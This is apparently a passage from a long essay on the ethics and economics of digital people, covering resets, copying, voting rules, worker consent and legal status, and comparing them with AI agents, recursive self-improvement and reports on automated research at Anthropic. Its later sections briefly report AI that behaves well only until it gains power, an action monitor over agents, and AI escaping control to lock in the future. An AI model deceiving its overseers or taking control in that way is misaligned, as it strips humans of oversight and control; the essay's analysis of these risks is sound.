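A reset erases whatever someone has become since her state was saved. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory, rather than identity. A one-night reset breaks few of these connections, but a 40-year reset would break most of them. The younger Ruth who woke up would know nothing of the older Ruth's marriage, work or friends.

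Some inhabitants would lose even more. If a couple had a child in year 30 and the controller returned their town to year 10, the child would cease to exist because she had no earlier state to return to, and her parents might not have the same child again. It is hard to see how this differs from killing her.

Earlier consent can justify some resets. An inspector who agrees in the morning to forget what she sees that afternoon knows roughly what she is giving up. Bostrom and Shulman also see value in letting people protect their ideals from momentary temptation, and someone might arrange in advance to be reset if she becomes addicted. Consent given 40 years earlier is a much weaker justification, because the younger Ruth is giving away a life she can't yet imagine. The older Ruth may object, and the child never agreed to the reset.

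A fairer rule would let a person withdraw her consent at any time before the reset. If the controller still wanted the old town back, he could start the saved version on another server and leave the present town running. This would use more computing power, but nobody would lose 40 years. A dictator could still exile her opponents this way. That would be bad for them, but better than erasure.

### Who may make copies, and who pays?

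In the Cold Takes scenario, digital people may copy themselves if they can give each copy the same guarantees that any other new digital person receives. The copies have their own rights and owe their creators nothing.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect that governments would restrict reproduction, perhaps with quotas or by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. Otherwise a few people could bankrupt the welfare system. Suppose a government divides $20 billion a year equally among a million residents, giving each $20,000. If one of them is a digital person who copies herself every night, and each copy does the same, each resident's share falls below $10,000 after 20 nights and below $600 after 25.

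A required deposit would prevent this, but it would also make most short-lived copies uneconomic. Running a copy for an hour costs about $1.14, while the deposit for a full life could be $375,000. Even if the copy retired at a thousandth of human speed, the deposit would be about $375, or 330 times the cost of running it for that hour of work. Employers would then make fewer copies and keep them longer. That might be good for the copies, but employers would lose much of the saving that makes short-lived copies attractive. Countries with looser rules might then outgrow those with strict ones, as Shulman argues about deletion.

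### One person, a million votes

A citizen who doubles every night becomes 1,048,576 people after 20 nights, enough to outvote a million others. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. The table compares some ways to do this, assuming the citizen makes as many copies as the law allows in the first 20 nights and none later.

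| Rule | Votes after 20 nights | Votes after 20 years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per person | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | The richest copier wins |
| One vote per original, shared by all copies | 1 | 1 | Copies never get a full vote, however different they become |
| One copy allowed per person | 2 | 2 | Hard to enforce, and slows economic growth |
| Votes weighted by how much a copy has changed | About 1 | Up to 1,048,576 | Requires intrusive tests and rewards exaggeration |
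| Full vote after 18 years | 1 | 1,048,576 | Delays the takeover without preventing it |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might have to share their voting power with their copies. This would remove the political reward for copying, but it would be unfair in Hanson's world, where most wages go to about a thousand families of copies. Each family would share one vote, so nearly the whole workforce would have only about a thousand votes, and a couple of thousand biological humans could outvote it.

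An 18-year waiting period would treat the copies more fairly because each would eventually get her own vote. If the wait were measured in subjective years, copies running at 1,000 times human speed could vote in less than a week. If it were measured in calendar years, the citizen could run her copies at a thousandth of human speed and pay only $180 for each vote. Requiring both 18 subjective years and 18 calendar years would raise the cost to at least $180,000 per vote. A billionaire could still buy over 5,000 votes, and more as computing got cheaper. It therefore seems best to have copies share their creator's vote at first and get their own after meeting both requirements, with a quota on how many copies people could make.

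Any such rule treats copies differently from people who were born. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came into existence, though equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. They test a rule by asking whether we would accept it for biological humans who could duplicate themselves. A temporary limit on votes might pass this test, but a permanent one would be harder to defend because the copies did not choose how they came into existence.

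### When digital people have the stronger claim

Equal rights could also leave biological humans with very little. Shulman and Bostrom define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that gets far more well-being than a human can from the same resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

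Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. They might be cheap to run. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital people alive for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Fast minds could also fit many subjective years into each calendar year. Engineers might even create minds capable of greater pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution may have made human pain stronger than human pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal brings a comparable gain. An artificial mind need not have this imbalance, but a faithful emulation of Ruth would keep it, so her advantage would come mainly from low running costs and speed.

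*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that the paper seems to confuse one being outweighing a human with many beings doing so together. If a million copies of Ruth each have an ordinary human claim, they outweigh a biological human only by their number. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice one person for the sake of many can deny that the copies should take priority, but would need a different reply to a single being who gains a thousand times as much from the same resources. A huge population of ordinary digital people could still exhaust a welfare budget or win every election.

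One response is never to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the view that morality requires making existing people happy but gives us no reason to create happy people. They reply that a strict version of this view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. This is almost as good by utilitarian standards as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think humans might also find it at least 90 percent as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

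The compromise works only after enormous growth. With 0.01 percent of income, humans would be as rich as today only once the economy had grown 10,000-fold, which would take about 35 years at 30 percent a year, and many would starve before then. With a share of 10 percent, which Bostrom and Shulman later mention as a possible minimum for present-day humanity, the wait would be about nine years. The human share would therefore have to start high and fall as the economy grew.

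Humans would also need to keep their share after digital people greatly outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement. They recognise that parents who engineered a child's wishes this way might wrong the child, partly because the new wish could conflict with deeper ones. They reply that designers could give an artificial mind more unified desires. That reply doesn't apply to digital people copied from humans, who would start with a full set of human desires.

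### Willing workers and free consent

Hanson expects most digital people to be poor and to work most of the time, but he thinks this need not make them miserable (quoted in Econlib, 2016). They need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or sudden death, and automation would leave them fairly interesting jobs. Most people around them would be poor too, so poverty would carry less shame.

Bryan Caplan argues that Hanson greatly overstates digital people's quality of life. Hanson notes that most humans in history have lived at subsistence level, but Caplan says this would hardly comfort a middle-class parent whose child was about to live that way. Both have a point, since a virtual office without hunger or back pain could be much better than a medieval farm, but a worker who can barely pay for her own computing time has little power to leave a bad employer.

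Hanson's workers may be willing, but that is weak evidence that their conditions are good. Suppose an employer offers a million people a job with 16-hour days, no holidays and deletion at the end. Only one accepts. The employer makes a million copies of her, and now every worker has agreed to the terms. Their unanimous consent is not evidence that the other 999,999 people were wrong to refuse, because the employer copied only the person who accepted.

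Her consent might still be free, since perhaps she loves the work and doesn't mind ending. But the terms may harm her even if she accepts them, and her copies may have no other way to pay for their running time. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think consent is necessary for work but can't reliably protect workers, especially when somebody has engineered it or when one unusually compliant person can be copied into an enormous underclass. They would also avoid creating minds likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation.

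Minimum conditions that no worker can sign away would help protect digital people, much as safety laws protect humans who would accept dangerous jobs. These rules would exclude some people who sincerely want the forbidden jobs, but that seems acceptable when one mistaken judgement about a worker's welfare could affect a million copies of her. A guaranteed income large enough to keep a digital person running would make it easier to refuse work, but the government could afford it only by limiting the number of copies.

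### Would rules for AI cover an emulated human?

Legal personhood is different from moral status. A company can own property and sue people even though it feels nothing, while an animal can suffer without being able to do either. A law could therefore give digital people property rights without settling whether they are conscious, or protect them from cruelty without letting them own anything.

Laws about AI might cover Ruth by accident. A statute that defined AI as any software that does tasks normally requiring human intelligence would include her. A ban on legal personhood for AI would then deny her rights, even if its drafters were thinking only of chatbots. A definition limited to systems trained on data might exclude her, but that would not make her a legal person. Legislators would need to mention emulated humans explicitly, and they could use Shulman and Bostrom's principle that a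 mind's material should not affect its status.

Courts would also have to decide whether a digital copy of a person is legally the same person as the original. If the scan destroyed the original's brain, a court might declare her dead and give her house to her heirs. If it decided instead that she had survived, two copies started on the same day could both claim her house, her job and her marriage.

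Policies on AI welfare would only partly protect her. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that large AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds, and that at least one real system be changed out of concern for its welfare. In 2023, they thought it was too early to call for government regulation, but they wanted oversight to become more independent over time and regulation to follow. A representative employed by an AI company would have no authority over the clinic that scanned Ruth or the technician who stole her file. She would have to rely on the police, who would need a law that treated the theft as more than a copyright offence.

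## AI systems without human-like minds

AI agents that have no feelings and don't think like humans could also bring about some of what Karnofsky expects from digital people. A firm that can copy a capable agent gets many of the benefits of copying Ruth. Whether such agents would produce a particular consequence depends on which of Ruth's properties it requires.

### What each consequence requires

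| Consequence | What it requires | What it doesn't require | Could AI without a human-like mind produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | Ability to do nearly all work, cheap copying, reinvestment | Experience, human-like thinking | Yes |
| A society that stays the same for a very long time | Capable agents that keep to a goal, and power to stop rivals | Experience, a goal that humans share | Yes, if its goals last |
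| Resetting a whole society | Inhabitants who run as software | Experience | Only for a society of AI systems |
| Cleaner social science | Copies that react as humans would | Experience | Mostly no |
| Vast numbers of lives that can go well or badly | Moral status | Ability to work | Only if the AI has moral status |

Growth requires workers that can be copied and owners who spend the proceeds on more copies. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky applies his growth loop to copies of people "or of entities with similar capabilities". An insurance firm that profits from a claims agent can buy more agents whether or not the agent enjoys its job, but there would be no loop if the owners spent all the profits on holidays. No single AI system would need Ruth's range of abilities, because one could design chips while another directed robots. Moral status would affect growth only indirectly, for example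 if courts let agents refuse work.

Lasting stability requires agents that keep enforcing the same rules and are strong enough to stop anyone who objects. An agent that behaves loyally protects the rules equally well whether or not it feels loyal. An AI system that escaped its developers' control and kept to a single aim could also lock in the future, under rules that no human chose.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that values might settle without much deliberate effort if people had invented every major technology, humans no longer died of old age, anyone could easily give AI a lasting goal, and AI did its job equally well whatever its goal. The last condition matters because competition has often favoured societies whose values made people work or fight harder. If an owner could give the best available AI worker any goal, competition would have much less effect on which goals survived.

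Resets work only on software. The mayor of a virtual town could return everybody to year 10, but a ruler with AI police and biological citizens could reset only the police. The citizens would remember everything since year 10, so she would have to control them through surveillance and threats. Large numbers of loyal AI agents might make this easier. A human society locked in this way would resemble a very thorough police state, and the lock-in would have to last through each new generation of citizens unless medicine ended ageing.

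Better social science requires copies that react as humans do. Cold Takes points out that researchers could learn about human nature even from unconscious duplicates of humans. If they instead made a thousand copies of an AI agent and had half of them meditate, they would learn only how the instruction to meditate affects that agent. A chatbot trained on human writing might predict how people would respond, but researchers would have to check its predictions on people, which is the slow and expensive step that copies were supposed to replace.

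The welfare stakes depend only on moral status, not on ability. A digital person can suffer even if they can't hold a job, whereas suffering is impossible for an agent without experiences, however capable it is. Nobody knows which AI systems have experiences, if any do, so in an economy with a trillion AI workers, the number whose lives matter morally could be anywhere from zero to a trillion.

### AI that automates science

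Karnofsky argues that if an AI system can do everything a good scientist does, copying it could restart the same growth loop as copying people with the Duplicator, without anyone having to scan a brain.

AI research also has a shorter loop, because a discovery about AI can make agents both cheaper and more capable, and the improved agents then look for the next discovery. A better emulation program would let a firm run more copies of Ruth on the same chips, but wouldn't make each copy any cleverer. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the AI loop would keep speeding up without extra staff or computing power. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. The computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years.

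In simplified notation, their condition for acceleration is:

d + r × c > 1

All three letters are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The first, c, is how much a gain in efficiency raises the models' capability, and r is how much a gain in capability increases the flow of new improvements. The third, d, is the direct effect of existing efficiency on that flow, and it is lower when new ideas are harder to find. Suppose d is 0.4 and c is 0.5. If r is 0.8, the total, d + cr, is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, r rises to 1.6, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

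Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude from this rough calculation that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

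Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stay mostly inside AI companies. The paper separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce goods and services. Only the narrow ones sustain the acceleration, so an insurance firm might see AI become superb at tuning software while getting little better at assessing flood damage. AI might also improve only some parts of the training process. In one of the paper's examples, training has two necessary parts whose computing requirements add up, and AI can improve only one. If both parts need the same amount of computing at first, cutting one part's requirement to zero halves the total, and then progress stalls.

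### Research by AI at Anthropic

Anthropic offers a partial test of the growth claim because it already uses many copies of its AI model, Claude, as researchers. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time, though Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. Anthropic compiled these figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages.

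Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much faster the company is progressing. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but those tasks never caused delays, new models arrive no sooner. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for the pace of progress. The company meets it if it makes two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

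METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was less sure. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

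METR also spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, which would mean that without AI's help, progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier.

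Outsiders can check little of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

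The main public evidence for a speed-up is that benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Rodriguez quotes, objects that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump. Allowing for that, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The blogger thezvi replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump could explain the scores of the public models but not those of the newer unreleased ones. Ord's objection also doesn't address the redacted evidence, which made METR take the higher figure more seriously. But the scores come from tasks that are easy to grade, so they don't show that AI has improved as quickly at messier work.

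On November 10, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. Zinner notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The new finding replaces Anthropic's earlier one that the pace had not doubled, but it relies partly on forecasts that outsiders can't see.

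### Why a doubled pace may not keep rising

Progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. If each improvement leads to 0.8 times as much improvement in the next development cycle, the gains shrink until they die out, and together with the original they add up to five times its size. If the number is 1.2, the gains keep growing. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can rise above 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. METR's findings are therefore compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which came out seven weeks earlier.

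Reports from Anthropic staff hint at a limit on how much AI can speed up its own development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while overall progress only doubled. By the waiting-time formula for fast minds, AI would then have left about 45 percent of the work no faster than before. If that work never sped up, even infinitely fast staff could make progress only 2.2 times as fast as before.

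The comparison is rough, because employees may overestimate their productivity and had the best model for only part of the year. Forecasters also disagree about how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making researchers' work five times as fast would double the pace of progress, while Anthropic's estimate implied that doubling it would require making their work about 40 times as fast. The new figures fall between the two, somewhat closer to Redwood's guess.

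The slow steps can also change. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, but AI might later do much of the reviewing. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration in the next year. Its reasons are redacted, so this finding is weaker public evidence than the benchmark scores.

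### What AI researchers can teach us about copied people

Anthropic's agents resemble the thousand copies of one chemist, because the company runs many copies of each model. The agents are clearly useful, which counts against the strongest form of the worry, that identical minds add nothing to each other. But humans still direct them, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions appear because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This is good evidence that copies can test ideas in parallel, but it does little to show that they can supply enough different ideas themselves.

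The doubled pace doesn't measure the return to copying either, because Anthropic's models improved while their number grew. The company could separate the effect of better models from the effect of more of them by keeping the model fixed and varying the number of agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power AI companies use to run AI researchers, and they ask the companies to publish it. For digital people, the effect of numbers matters most, since copying Ruth doesn't make her cleverer.

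Her copies would also cost far more at first. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents needed the 20,000 chips assumed earlier for a brain emulation, together they would need 600 million, or 15 times the world's expected stock. AI agents can do useful research with less hardware, but that doesn't make a faithful copy of a human brain any cheaper to run.

The evidence covers only the first part of the growth loop, in which AI helps to produce better AI. Individual companies may already have a version of the full loop, because more capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Anthropic's figures don't measure whether the wider economy is growing faster, and its research takes place mostly on computers. The figures make explosive growth more plausible than it was when Karnofsky wrote, but a factory that builds robots to build more factories would be much more direct evidence.

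### Known motives and broad competence

An employer who copies Ruth knows roughly what the copy will be like. Ruth's colleagues know from years of watching her that she doesn't cheat clients and that she gets bored on Fridays. She can also handle problems nobody trained her for, such as calming an angry caller while the computers are down. Copying might put her in a strange situation, but she would start with ordinary human motives.

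An AI agent might have neither advantage. It might prove difficult theorems but fail at a simple errand. Its developers also can't infer its motives from good behaviour, since it could behave well for reasons that stop applying once it has more power. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans.

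Anthropic's precautions reflect this. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action by the company's agents before they carry it out, which few employers would feel the need to do with Ruth. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Many of these may have been honest mistakes, so the number doesn't show how often the agents had bad motives.

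Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect engineers to build AI that can do any human job before anyone emulates a brain, though emulation could plausibly follow soon after. They also think developers could eventually make the AI's goals steadier than a human's. An engineer might store an AI system's goal separately from its knowledge, so that learning new facts wouldn't change the goal. Ruth's values, by contrast, seem to be spread through her habits and intuitions. Developers could also design AI whose reasoning they can read directly, which would be much harder with a brain that nobody designed.

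A government might be able to preserve its founder's wishes without a saved copy of her mind. An AI system could spend years questioning her about unusual cases and then apply her answers after her death. But it would have to predict her answers to questions she never considered, whereas an emulation of her could answer them itself.

These advantages depend on solving the alignment problem, that is, getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and his co-authors suspect that enough time and effort would solve it, but they don't predict that developers will take the time. They think AI systems with unintended goals could permanently take control from humans if developers keep building more capable AI without solving the problem. Failure could therefore still lock in the future, because an AI system can hold a goal steadily even if the goal is a mistake.

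### Capable AI beside beings that only feel

Karnofsky's second link between AI and digital people is a "team" in which unfeeling AI does the work and less skilled digital beings have the experiences.

This division could arise even if the digital beings were as capable as Ruth. Suppose running her costs $10,000 a year and an unfeeling agent that does the same job costs $1,000. No firm would hire her for her work alone. She would still meet both of Karnofsky's conditions, because she is as capable as people are today, but the economy would no longer depend on her work. If designed AI comes first, digital people might never have the central economic role that he and Hanson describe.

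Growth would then no longer guarantee a large population of beings with moral status. In Hanson's world, employers run more copies of Ruth because her copies earn money, but on a team, someone has to choose to spend money on the members who feel. If an AI economy produced $10,000 trillion a year, roughly 100 times today's world output, its owners could support 10 billion digital people at $10,000 each per year by spending 1 percent of it. If they spent everything on more chips instead, the economy would grow faster but support no digital people.

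The split would remove one reason to mistreat digital people, because anyone who stole Ruth's file to make her answer email would lose money. It would also make her more dependent, since she couldn't pay for her computing time with wages. Savings, a share in AI companies or a legal right to support could replace those wages, but she would need to secure these while she still had some bargaining power.

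An AI system without feelings couldn't replace a copied human in every use. A company testing which advertisement frightens people, or a government testing which threat silences them, would still need minds that react as humans do. If AI did all the other work, experiments like these could become the main commercial reason to copy a human.
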